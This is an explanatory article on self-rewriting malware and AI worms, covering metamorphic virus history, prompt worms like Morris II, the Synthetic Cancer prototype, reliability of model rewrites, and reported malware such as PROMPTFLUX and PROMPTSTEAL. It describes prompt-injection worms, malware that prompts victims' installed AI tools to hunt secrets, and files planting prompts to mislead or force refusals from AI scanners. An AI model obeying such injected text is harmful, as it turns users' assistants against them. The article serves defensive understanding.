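# Self-rewriting malware and AI worms driven by language models

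## What are self-rewriting malware and AI worms?

Self-rewriting malware is malicious software that replaces its own code with a differently written version that does the same thing. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, but the phrase "AI worm" now covers two different things. A prompt worm is a piece of text that makes an AI application copy it into output that other AI applications will read. A model-driven worm is a program that breaks into machines and uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to choose and write its attacks. Virus writers were already producing self-rewriting code in the 1990s. Researchers presented the first prompt worm in 2024 and a working model-driven worm in 2026.

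### Malware and the two ways of spotting it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the victim's systems. A virus copies itself into host programs or data files, and often relies on a person to open or run them. A worm is self-contained and usually needs no one to open or run it. It may spread by exploiting a flaw in a network service or by emailing itself out.

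A dropper is a program that puts other malware on a machine and starts it. The payload is the part of the malware that does what the attacker wants, such as stealing files or encrypting them for ransom, as opposed to the parts that spread the malware or hide it. Souppaya and Scarfone advised organisations against spending much time sorting incidents into the classic categories, since many or most malware samples already combined several of them.

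Antivirus programs rely mainly on signature detection, which compares a file with patterns from malware that analysts have already examined. A pattern can be a plain string of bytes or a string with wildcards that match any value. This works very well on malware that has been seen before, but much less well on malware tailored to one victim. That problem predates language models. By 2013, according to the same handbook, off-the-shelf toolkits let unskilled attackers produce customised malware, and signature-based tools could not keep up with attackers who sent each victim something unique.

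Behavioural detection examines what a program does on a machine or network. A tool on a single computer can monitor running processes, changes to files and settings, and network connections. A network tool first records which machines normally communicate, by which protocols and in what volume, and then flags large departures from that baseline. A copy of the malware with entirely new code still has to access files or contact other machines to achieve anything, so rewriting the code alone does not hide it. However, network tools often cannot determine whether malware caused a deviation, so someone has to investigate.

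### How code came to change itself

It is easy to write the same program in different ways. For example, one program that prints the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 might start at zero and add each number in turn, while another might multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both print 5,050, so a user could not tell them apart, but their instructions have almost nothing in common. A signature taken from the first version would miss the second, while a tool that monitored only behaviour would treat them as identical.

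Virus writers arrived at self-rewriting code in stages, and at first they hid the code instead of rewriting it. An encrypted virus scrambles its body with a key and carries a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles the body when the virus runs. Cascade, a virus for the DOS operating system that preceded Windows, was among the first to do this. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) explains that the decryptor stays constant, so a scanner can recognise the virus by it.

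Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001), a survey by two antivirus researchers at Symantec, describes a Windows virus that could build 96 different decryptors, few enough for an analyst to list. Polymorphic code can generate a practically endless number of decryptors, so the outer layer changes in each copy while the core stays the same. Mark Washburn wrote an early example, known as 1260, in 1990. When a ready-made mutation engine by a virus writer with the pseudonym Dark Avenger began to circulate, most scanners in one set of tests missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. The missed files could go on infecting others until the whole machine was infected and the scanner reported nothing.

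A polymorphic virus varies its wrapping, but it has to unpack the same body into memory before it can run. Antivirus firms therefore built emulators, simulated computers in which a scanner can run a suspect file until the body appears and then match it against known viruses. By 2001, Ször and Ferrie could write that most polymorphic viruses "are considered boring".

Metamorphic code changes its own body in each copy, so it need not have a decryptor or a constant body that an emulator can wait for it to decrypt. Some metamorphic viruses translate their machine code into an intermediate form, edit that form and translate it back, and the code that does the editing changes too. This is self-rewriting malware in the full sense, whereas polymorphic viruses change only the encryption and decryptor around a constant body.

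Early metamorphic viruses often changed their code only superficially. Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, kept its instructions and changed only which registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) they used, so a signature with wildcards could still catch it. Win32/Ghost, which researchers discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines. This allowed 10!, or 3,628,800, versions of the virus, yet an ordinary search string still found it because each subroutine remained intact. How hard a virus is to detect therefore depends less on how many variants it has than on whether any part of it stays constant. The Win95/Zperm family, from later in 2000, kept very little constant. It scattered jumps and filler through its code and sometimes swapped an instruction for an equivalent one. No search string would find it, either on disk or in memory, so scanner makers had to write special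 detection routines.

Win32/Apparition, one of the viruses in the survey, looks like a forerunner of the current cases. It carried its own source code, the human-readable text of the program. When it found a compiler, which turns source code into machine code, it added or removed meaningless lines and recompiled itself. Ször and Ferrie remark that changing source code is much simpler than changing the compiled program. They thought it fortunate that Apparition never became a major problem, and they worried that a worm might use the same method. A language model can now do the editing that a fixed routine did in Apparition.

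According to a rough estimate in the same survey, a virus writer might spend weeks or months on a new polymorphic virus, often one too buggy to spread, while a researcher might need between a few minutes and a few days to detect it. The estimate comes from the defenders' side and covers only polymorphic viruses. Still, it suggests that a language model could matter most by reducing the work of writing the engine.

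### Language models and the applications around them

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. This input is called the prompt. Program code is also text, so a model can write new code or rewrite existing code without changing what it does.

Most software that uses a language model does so through a remote service. The model's developer runs it on its own servers, and the customer's program sends requests over the internet with a secret key that identifies the account. The developer can therefore refuse a request or cancel the key. A runtime model call is a request of this kind that malware sends while it is running on a machine. Malware can also use these calls to get commands to execute, without rewriting its own code.

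An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. Users can run it on their own hardware, so the developer can't cut off their access by cancelling a key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. It also warns that people can tamper with open-weight models and use them without oversight.

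An agent is a language model connected to tools, files or accounts so that it can act over many steps. A simple example is an email assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. The assistant receives both its instructions and the emails as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in data, such as an email or a web page, and the application treats them as commands.

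Security researchers first understood prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older trick in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this analogy is now too narrow, and that there is a new class of malware, "promptware", which is triggered by prompts and works through several stages, as ordinary malware does. Among 36 studies and real-world incidents, the paper counts at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more of those stages. Because the sample mixes researchers' demonstrations with real incidents, the count shows that multistage attacks are possible, but not how often criminals carry them out.

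Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which fetches stored documents and gives them to a model as context for its answer. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes how this usually works. One algorithm turns each document into a fixed-length list of numbers, a second measures how close each list is to the one for the user's query, and the closest documents go to the model with the query. If the store is a mailbox, a stranger can add text to it by sending a message.

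### Three jobs for a model

An attacker can use a language model to rewrite malware's code. The malware sends its source code to the model, which returns a differently worded version, and the malware saves that version for its next run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one example, PROMPTFLUX, a dropper it classes as experimental. The rewriting changes how the malware looks but not its purpose, and the model needs no information about the victim.

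A language model can also carry a malicious prompt. The attacker supplies only text, and the model belongs to the victim's own assistant. Cohen and colleagues named their example, Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988 and tested it on email assistants they had built. They describe three functions that any worm needs: the model repeats the prompt in its output (replication), does some harm (payload) and passes the message to new assistants (propagation). Schneier, in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, called it "a natural extension of prompt injection", which seems right because the new element is that the model reproduces the injected text in its output. The worm doesn't need an executable file to spread, so a scanner that looks for malicious programs has nothing to match.

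Finally, a model can plan attacks by analyzing a target and working out how to break into it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, built a worm that does this, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures. They contrast it with worms such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017 using a fixed set of exploits and could be stopped by patching those flaws. They call the older design "encoded logic" and their own "generated logic". A worm of the newer kind can change its attack from one machine to the next without rewriting its own code.

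One program can use a model in more than one of these ways, but the evidence for each has to be kept separate. Measurements of how well scanners recognise rewritten code don't help predict how far a malicious email can spread between assistants, and neither helps predict whether a worm can break into an unfamiliar server.

### Narrow programs and broad models

All three programs are "non-general", meaning that each has one narrow purpose and can't be set to any other task. PROMPTFLUX is meant to install something and avoid detection, Morris II to copy itself and misuse email, and the Toronto worm to break into computers and spread.

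The model that such a program uses may still be general-purpose. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, a summary of an international review of AI risks in the trade magazine Security Management, describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The Gemini model that PROMPTFLUX calls easily fits that description. Whether PROMPTFLUX counts as "software without general intelligence" therefore depends on what "software" covers. If it covers only the program that the attacker releases, PROMPTFLUX and Regswap both clearly qualify. If it also covers the model, Regswap still qualifies, but PROMPTFLUX is debatable because a general-purpose system does its rewriting.

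When malware uses a language model through a remote service, the script and the model are easy to tell apart. The script is on the victim's machine and the model is on the provider's servers, so a script that loses the connection can no longer obtain new versions of itself. The Toronto worm blurs this distinction because it installs a copy of its model on captured machines that have a suitable graphics processor, making the model part of the infection.

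Even so, a model that can attempt many tasks may do them badly. Guan and colleagues report that models small enough to run on one graphics processor write exploit code with syntax errors, retry attacks that have already failed and lose track of which connection leads to which target. A surrounding framework of specialised prompts, memory and tools makes up for much of this. Readers who agree about what the worm does could still disagree about whether to call it general, depending on whether they give more weight to the range of tasks the model can attempt or to its clumsiness. Morris II, at the other extreme, is a short text that has no abilities of its own and acts entirely through the victim's assistant.

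## How does a program use a language model to rewrite its own code?

The program asks a language model to reword its code and saves the reply in place of the old version. The new version must be able to do the same.

Changing the code once is easier than making sure the new copy can still rewrite itself. A copy that still steals files but has lost this ability is ordinary malware whose code stays the same, so a scanner can catch it from then on with a single signature.

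### The loop and its weak points

The program first needs its own source code. A script already has it, because a script is a text file that an interpreter runs directly. A compiled program contains only machine code, so it would have to carry its source and find a compiler, as Win32/Apparition did. This is probably why so many of the current examples are scripts.

Next, the program has to reach a model, which it can't do if the machine is offline or the provider has cancelled the key. The reply may be a refusal. A program that didn't check the reply would save the refusal over its own code and stop working, since English prose isn't a valid script. The model may also return harmless code. When researchers at the security firm Netskope asked GPT-5 for malicious code, it returned safer, non-malicious alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security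 threats*. Such code may run without an error, so a program that checked only for errors could replace itself with the harmless version.

The reply also has to contain only code. Chat models often put formatting marks around code or add a sentence of explanation, and a long reply can end before the code is complete. Even if the new code runs, it may no longer do what the old version did.

Some losses in a rewrite matter only when the program next tries to rewrite itself. The request to the model is part of the program, so the model may reword it too. The access key must also be copied exactly. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a variant of PROMPTFLUX whose developer tried to solve this by having the model copy the key and the rewriting logic into each new version.

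### How Synthetic Cancer failed

Zimmerman and Zollikofer ran into most of these problems in *Synthetic Cancer* (2024). They built a prototype worm, which they call a weekend project, as an entry for the Swiss AI Safety Prize. On each machine, GPT-4 rewrote the worm file by file. The worm then passed the victim's past email conversations to a model, which drafted a reply encouraging the recipient to open the attached copy. The worm needed a machine with Outlook and logged-in email accounts, and a recipient willing to run the attachment.

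GPT-4 sometimes added formatting to the code or changed what the code did. The researchers controlled this by adjusting their request, but they expected the problem to return over a long chain of rewrites, because each one also changes the request inside the worm.

The refusals came at the second rewrite. In the first, GPT-4 followed the worm's prompt but renamed some variables, for example to "WORM". When the new copy submitted its own code for rewriting, the code contained that name, and GPT-4 refused. The copy could therefore no longer reproduce, though a test that only ran it would have found nothing wrong.

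Zimmerman and Zollikofer had restricted the worm to answering one email conversation, but some second-generation copies had also lost this safety limit and answered every conversation in the inbox. The researchers stopped the chain at that point. This copying error would have made the worm spread faster.

With the safety limits in place, the researchers could show the worm spreading to two hosts but not to a third. They estimate that about half of all second rewrites fail, but say they have no concrete data for this figure. They count copies that broke a safety limit as failures, though an attacker might have accepted some of these. They also suggest that a stronger model and five or ten emails per copy could produce growing chains of infection, but they did not test this. The prototype therefore shows that a model can rewrite a worm's code without breaking it, but it is still unclear whether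 the worm could keep working through repeated rewrites.

### Writing the code afresh each time

A program can avoid inherited errors by never rewriting itself. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the security company HYAS Labs demonstrated a program called BlackMamba. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) describes it as a proof of concept that uses a language model to write a keylogger, a tool that records what someone types, while the program is running. It showed that malware could get its harmful part from a model on demand. It did not test repeated self-rewriting, because the model wrote the keylogger from scratch and did not have to pass on the ability to rewrite.

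*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University that contains requests in ordinary language and no ready-made malicious code. An open-weight model writes the code at run time, and the researchers report that it could carry out a whole ransomware attack, from exploring the machine to writing the extortion note, without a person involved.

A program that requests fresh code each time can recover from bad code by sending the same request again, while a program that overwrites itself with bad code cannot. However, the program that starts afresh keeps its requests and the code around them the same in every copy, so a scanner can match them. This is the reverse of a polymorphic virus, which has a constant body inside a varying wrapper.

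The program may often need to ask the model again. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* reports that models could generate malicious code on demand, but that their scripts for recognising a virtual machine (a simulated computer that analysts use) worked too rarely to rely on. Most evidence in this area comes from such demonstrations and tests. According to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a review by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 97% of 405 AI-related malware samples had never turned up in a customer's systems.

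### A model compared with a classical engine

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Code Mutation* (2024) notes that metamorphic malware has traditionally relied on rule-based engines. Typical rules add filler, as Win95/Zperm did, or swap registers, as Win95/Regswap did. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes MetamorphASM, a benchmark of 328,200 disguised code samples that includes both techniques.

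Each rewriting rule is small enough for its author to check once. For instance, adding a number to itself always gives the same result as doubling it, so an engine can replace either operation with the other. If every rule preserves the program's function, any sequence of rules does too, so the thousandth copy works as well as the first. This holds only if the author writes and implements the rules correctly, which virus writers often failed to do. The engine also runs on the infected machine without outside help, and it is small enough to be copied along with the virus.

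A model saves the attacker the work of writing an engine, and it can also make changes that no one planned for. A rule-based engine would switch between the two ways of summing the numbers from 1 to 100 only if someone had written a rule for it, whereas a model can make the change because both methods appear in its training data.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) measured how much versions of offensive code differ when a model writes them for a multi-stage attack. It compared the programs as trees of nested instructions and found an average distance between versions of 0.24 to 0.38, where 0 means an identical structure. The paper describes the variation as "wide but shallow". Asking the model explicitly for variety made the structures differ more, but models that represent code by its meaning still could not distinguish the versions in three of the four stages.

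Repeated rewriting may produce fewer new variants over time. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 pieces of Java code for readability five times in a row. The early rounds changed the code a lot, and later rounds changed it less. A request to disguise the code would push the changes in other directions. Still, *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites similar results elsewhere, including one in which repeatedly paraphrased text often ended up alternating between two versions. If a malware lineage stabilized in the same way, a few signatures might match most of its later copies.

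Each new version also costs money, which isn't true of a classical engine. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* puts the cost at under $0.73 for a complete, tested payload. At that price, hourly rewriting would cost less than $17.52 a day for one machine and less than $175,200 a day for 10,000. A small script would be cheaper to rewrite, and if an attacker used a stolen key, its owner would be charged.

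### How long one lineage lasts

Suppose each rewrite has the same chance, q, of producing a program that works and can rewrite itself again, independently of the others. The chance of surviving two rewrites is then q × q, and the chance of surviving n rewrites is q^n. The values of q below are hypothetical.

| Chance that one rewrite succeeds (q) | Lineages still working after 24 rewrites | Lineages still working after 168 rewrites |
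|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 18% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 85% |

One PROMPTFLUX variant was meant to rewrite itself every hour. At that rate, the columns show a day and a week. If a model gets 95% of rewrites right (q = 0.95), more than half of the lineages would be dead within 14 hours. For half of them to last 30 days, q would have to be about 0.999.

The attacker can improve these odds by rewriting less often. At q = 0.95 and one rewrite a day, about 21% of lineages would last 30 days. But each version would stay unchanged for 24 hours, which gives defenders more time to find it and distribute a signature. The attacker can also keep the last working version as a backup so that the lineage survives a bad rewrite, but the backup is one more file that a scanner can recognise.

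The formula treats every rewrite alike, which is probably wrong. If the code changes less with each rewrite, later rewrites should break less. But Synthetic Cancer describes a harmless-looking change in one rewrite that caused a refusal in the next, so later rewrites could instead fail more often.

### How often rewritten code still works

The most careful measurement of whether a model's rewrites preserve a program's behavior comes from harmless code. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs without changing what the programs did. They ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted a rewrite as broken if any output differed.

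Of the 3,538 rewrites in the final analysis, 933 (about 26%) were broken. The best model, GPT-4o, broke 19% and the worst, Codestral, broke 35%. Two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each broke about 22%. The models broke longer programs more often, with 32% of the complete programs in one dataset broken compared with 22% of the single functions in another. Dristi and Dwyer had already removed 830 rewrites that did not compile or ran out of time. If all of those were useless too, about 60% of the original 4,368 rewrites were sound.

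If q is a success rate of 74%, fewer than one lineage in a thousand would survive 24 rewrites. That estimate is probably too low for malware, which can often survive a wrong answer to an unusual input as long as it does its main job. But none of these programs had to preserve the ability to rewrite itself, which Synthetic Cancer suggests is a large part of the difficulty.

*RefactorAssist* (2026) reports similar numbers using ordinary software tests. The median pass rate on the first attempt was about 74%, and GPT-4o again did best, with 80.8%.

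Newer models seem to do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Peitek and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 broke working code in every round, but they call these breaks "rare but non-zero". *REFINE* (2026) reports success rates of 92% to 98% for three recent models, including GPT-5.5, but it checks the text and structure of the code, which doesn't prove that the old and new versions behave alike. A q above 0.95 therefore looks plausible for short programs and current models, but 0.999 would need much stronger evidence.

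Longer chains of rewrites seem to produce more errors, though the studies that measured them asked for more than an equivalent copy. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) had models revise code over several turns of conversation, following instructions like those developers give. The average share of correct programs fell from 0.822 to 0.539 on one set of problems and from 0.746 to 0.438 on another. GPT-5 Nano lost 19% of its correctness, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B lost 69%. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tested vague requests for improvement. With some of these requests, pass rates that began as high as 90% fell to almost zero by the fourth turn, and one model's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Such growth would make it harder for a self-rewriting program to fit its own code into its request to the model.

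The best evidence on whether actual malware still works after a model rewrites it comes from *LLMalMorph* (2025), which used an open-weight model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples. It then checked whether the variants that antivirus engines detected less often still worked. About 86% of such variants of RedPetya did, but only 20% of those of Conti, a more complex piece of ransomware in which the model had altered several critical functions.

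Even those figures include human help. When a variant didn't compile, one of the researchers repaired it by hand, which took 13.67 hours in total, or a little over a minute per variant. That is little work for a human attacker, but any of those compilation errors would have stopped a program running alone on a victim's machine. The experiment also never rewrote a variant that had already been rewritten, so it doesn't show what happens over successive copies.

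A program could try to make up for an unreliable model by testing each new version and asking for another if it fails. *Metamorphic Malware Evolution* (Madani, 2024) proposed a self-testing engine along these lines for evaluating malware detectors. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, the programs' existing tests missed 202 of the 933 broken rewrites. If all 2,605 sound rewrites passed, just under 93% of accepted versions would be sound. About 17% of lineages would then survive 24 rewrites, compared with 0.06% without tests.

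Even with that large improvement, five out of six lineages are still lost within a day. Better tests would help more, but the malware would have to either rewrite the tests along with the rest of its code or leave them unchanged, which would give scanners a constant part to match. An ordinary functional test would also have passed the Synthetic Cancer copy that had a variable called "WORM". To catch that problem, the program would have to attempt the next rewrite before accepting the current one, which would at least double its calls to the model.

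### Where the model comes from

The easiest way to get a model is to call a remote service. The malware can stay small, the victim's machine needs no special hardware, and the attacker can use a far stronger model than most victims could run. But the attacker then depends on a company that can refuse requests or cancel the key, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. Zimmerman and Zollikofer doubt that providers can prevent this misuse entirely, because a request to rewrite a worm can look much like a programmer's request to tidy up some code. GPT-4's refusals of their own requests show that providers can stop some of it.

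Malware can also use an AI tool that the victim has already installed, so the attacker needs no key and the requests go through the victim's account. The credential stealer QUIETVAULT searches for secrets this way. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, is a rare measurement of how well this works. It examines an August 2025 attack on users of Nx, a toolkit for software developers, in which the malware prompted AI tools on the victims' machines to find sensitive files.

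About half of the victims had at least one such tool. Some tools had no working login or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders the tool could read blocked almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini. Overall, the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. The rate would probably be lower for self-rewriting malware on ordinary computers, because rewriting a program is harder than finding files and developers are presumably more likely than most people to have these tools.

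The remaining option is for the malware to carry the model's weights (its parameters) with it. No provider can then cut off access, and the loop can run offline. But a model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 15 GB. Each machine would need 20 minutes to download it at 100 megabits per second. The model also has to fit into memory to run at a useful speed, and on a laptop with 16 GB it would leave almost no room for anything else. Zimmerman and Zollikofer noted that weights were too large for an email attachment, so a worm like theirs would have to download them after infection. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model only on captured machines that could handle it.

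Smaller models are easier for malware to carry, but they may be too weak. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 0.75 GB and downloads in a minute. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* tested seven small models, and only the largest, at 1.5 billion parameters, was usable. The versions of the code it produced differed because its output was unstable, not because of deliberate restructuring.

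Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, got better results from a model of that size. They tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on two short tasks that an intruder might carry out after breaking in. In the most favourable set-up, the largest model produced a working program within five tries at least 99% of the time. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 62% of single tries would reach 99%. The tasks also required only short new programs, which is much less demanding than rewriting a whole piece of malware and preserving its ability to rewrite itself again. Hortea and colleagues conclude that even these models need too much computing power for widespread use in today's malware, though they expect that obstacle to shrink as compact models improve.

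## Which reported malware has called a language model while running?

Security firms and researchers have described at least eight malicious programs that contain code for calling a language model while running. Only PROMPTFLUX has code for rewriting itself, and Google's analysts found no evidence that it could compromise a victim. They saw two of the others, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, in real operations, but both use a model to find or collect data and do not change their own code.

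The table draws on three reports by Google Threat Intelligence Group and on Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), which summarises Unit 42's study of two samples. ESET, a Slovak security company, found two of the eight programs. "None described" means that the published account mentions no such behaviour, though the program may still have it.

| Program | Who reported it, and when | What it requested from the model | Rewrote its own code? | Spread by itself? | Seen in real operations? |
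|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google Threat Intelligence Group; found June 2025 | Code for evading antivirus programs; in one variant, an hourly rewrite of its whole source | Designed to, but the update function was switched off | Tried to copy itself to removable and network drives | No, experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Google Threat Intelligence Group; found June 2025 | Windows commands for collecting system details and documents | No | None described | Yes, against Ukraine |
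| PromptLock | ESET, 2025 | Scripts for exploring, stealing and encrypting files | No | None described | No, a university prototype |
| QUIETVAULT | Google Threat Intelligence Group; November 2025 | A search for more secrets on the victim's machine | No | None described | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | Google Threat Intelligence Group; found September 2025 | Code that downloads and starts other malware | No | None described | No, probably a proof of concept |
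| Unnamed infostealer | Unit 42; March 2026 | Nothing useful, because the feature did not work | None described | None described | Unclear |
| Unnamed dropper | Unit 42; March 2026 | A verdict on whether the machine was safe to infect | None described | None described | Unclear |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET; further analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group in May 2026 | Taps and swipes to perform on an Android phone | No | None described | Unclear |

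### PROMPTFLUX

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a dropper written in the Windows scripting language VBScript, in early June 2025. When the victim opens the file, it runs a decoy installer to hide its activity. One sample had a name suggesting screen-recording software. Google could not link the malware to a known group, but thought such filenames suggested financially motivated criminals who did not much care which country or industry their victims were in.

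The script contains a module that its developer called "Thinking Robot". This module periodically contacts Gemini, using a key stored in the script, and requests new code for evading antivirus software. The script saves the replies to a log file. The module always calls the current release of one Gemini model, so it would keep working if an older release were retired.

A separate function was meant to use the replies to update the script, but the developer had commented it out, so the interpreter skipped it. In those samples, PROMPTFLUX was apparently collecting Gemini's suggestions without acting on them. The developer had also disabled other unfinished features and limited the number of calls to Gemini. Google took all this as evidence that the malware was still in development or testing.

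Another variant replaces "Thinking Robot" with a function named "Thinging", which prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Google describes this design as "a recursive cycle of mutation", but its report doesn't follow a series of copies from one rewrite to the next. Nobody outside Google can therefore tell whether the script ever completed a rewrite, or how many it would have gone through before it stopped working.

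PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and to mapped network drives, which are folders on other machines that Windows shows like local disks. Virus writers used both routes long before language models existed, and Gemini plays no part in the copying. But PROMPTFLUX is the only program in the table that combines a plan for rewriting itself with an attempt to spread, which makes it the closest thing to a self-rewriting worm reported from outside a research project. Google judged that it did "not demonstrate an ability to compromise a victim network or device", and then disabled the accounts behind it.

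### PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT

In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, attack Ukraine with malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

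PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim answers questions about the picture they want, the program sends requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It reaches the model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably using stolen access tokens. One request is for Windows commands that list the machine's hardware, running processes and network details. Another is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it receives without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

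The model adds little here. Any competent programmer could have written those commands into the file, which would also have removed a possible point of failure. Leaving them out helps the attacker because a scanner can't match them in the file. The malware's disguise as an image generator may also help, since such a program has an innocent reason to contact an AI platform.

Later samples of PROMPTSTEAL had extra layers of disguise and a different way of contacting the attackers' server. Google treats this as continued development, meaning that people changed the program between releases. Self-rewriting would also produce samples with different code, so such differences are poor evidence that malware rewrites itself unless an analyst can also find the code that does the rewriting.

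QUIETVAULT, the other program that Google saw in operations, is written in JavaScript and steals credentials for GitHub, where developers store code, and NPM, a registry of JavaScript packages. It posts what it steals to a public GitHub repository. It also prompts AI tools already installed on the machine to search for other secrets.

QUIETVAULT can still steal its main targets, GitHub and NPM credentials, if the AI tools are missing or refuse to run this search. That matters because the AI step often failed in the similar attack on Nx users.

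### How a university prototype became a threat

PromptLock is ransomware for Windows and Linux that has a language model write its scripts while it runs. It is a prototype that Raz and colleagues built at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, for their *Ransomware 3.0* paper. ESET first took it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's article *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

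The mistake is understandable because a file shows what a program can do, but not who wrote it or whether anyone has used it on a victim. PromptLock was a working university prototype, and such a prototype looks much the same as the first version of a criminal's tool.

Google listed PromptLock as a proof of concept by November 2025, but errors about it continued. Later that month, *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025) quoted Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security-training company KnowBe4, as saying that Google's researchers placed PromptLock in a "development and testing phase". Google had written that about PROMPTFLUX. The mistake makes PromptLock sound like a criminal tool in testing, which may soon have victims, when it is a finished university experiment that will have none unless someone copies it.

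An NYU Tandon article added to the confusion by opening with AI-powered malware "in the wild" and moving straight on to PromptLock, which nobody had released against real victims. The article also cites Google's findings as confirmation that attackers are now creating similar malware. PROMPTSTEAL is similar in that it requests commands from a model, but none of the programs Google saw in operations carried out a whole ransomware attack, which PromptLock could do.

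### Malware that only looks as if it calls a model

FRUITSHELL appears in Google's November 2025 table of malware with AI capabilities, with the status "observed in operations", but it doesn't belong in this count. It is a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's server and runs the commands it receives. Its code contains fixed prompts meant to mislead security tools that use a language model. FRUITSHELL doesn't send these prompts to a model, so a model receives them only if a defender gives it the file to examine.

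Google's table lists three families with that status, but only two of them use a model. The third, FRUITSHELL, attacks the defender's model, which is a form of prompt injection.

Others have since used the same idea. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes malware loaders whose files contain extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The likely purpose is to make an AI scanner refuse the file and miss the malicious JavaScript underneath. Google reported these loaders alongside DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer from the criminal group TeamPCP.

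Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a language model had probably written much of the code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both are excluded here because this happened before the programs ran. The hackers used the model to produce filler that would make the programs look harmless. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL has comments identifying blocks of code that do nothing.

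The filler in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM resembles the junk instructions that Win95/Zperm scattered through its code in 2000, but Zperm could produce new junk for each copy. A language model generated their filler before the malware reached any victim. Neither program calls a model while running, and neither can vary its own filler.

### HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY and two smaller cases

HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed request for C# source code. It compiles the reply and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. The new code then downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that HONESTCUE, unlike PROMPTFLUX, uses the model to supply one of its functions rather than to update itself.

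Three months later, a one-line summary in Google's May report said that HONESTCUE requests ways to disguise VBScript so that it can modify itself, which is almost exactly how Google had described PROMPTFLUX in November. The February account is more reliable, because it rests on a detailed examination of the samples and HONESTCUE receives C#, not VBScript. The May description was probably an editing mistake, but anyone who read only that report would count two self-rewriting malware families instead of one.

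The HONESTCUE samples also look like experiments. One uses Gemini only to write a program that prints a greeting. Many differ only slightly, and a single account submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus scanners. Google concluded that one person or a small group with modest skills was probably testing a proof of concept.

Unit 42's March 2026 study covered two samples, an infostealer and a dropper. The infostealer contained code for calling GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, but the feature did not work. Securitricks repeats the researchers' description of it as "AI theater". The dropper used a model to assess the machine before installing its payload. Unlike the other families, it requested a decision from the model. Malware has long been able to check for signs of an analyst's computer using fixed rules.

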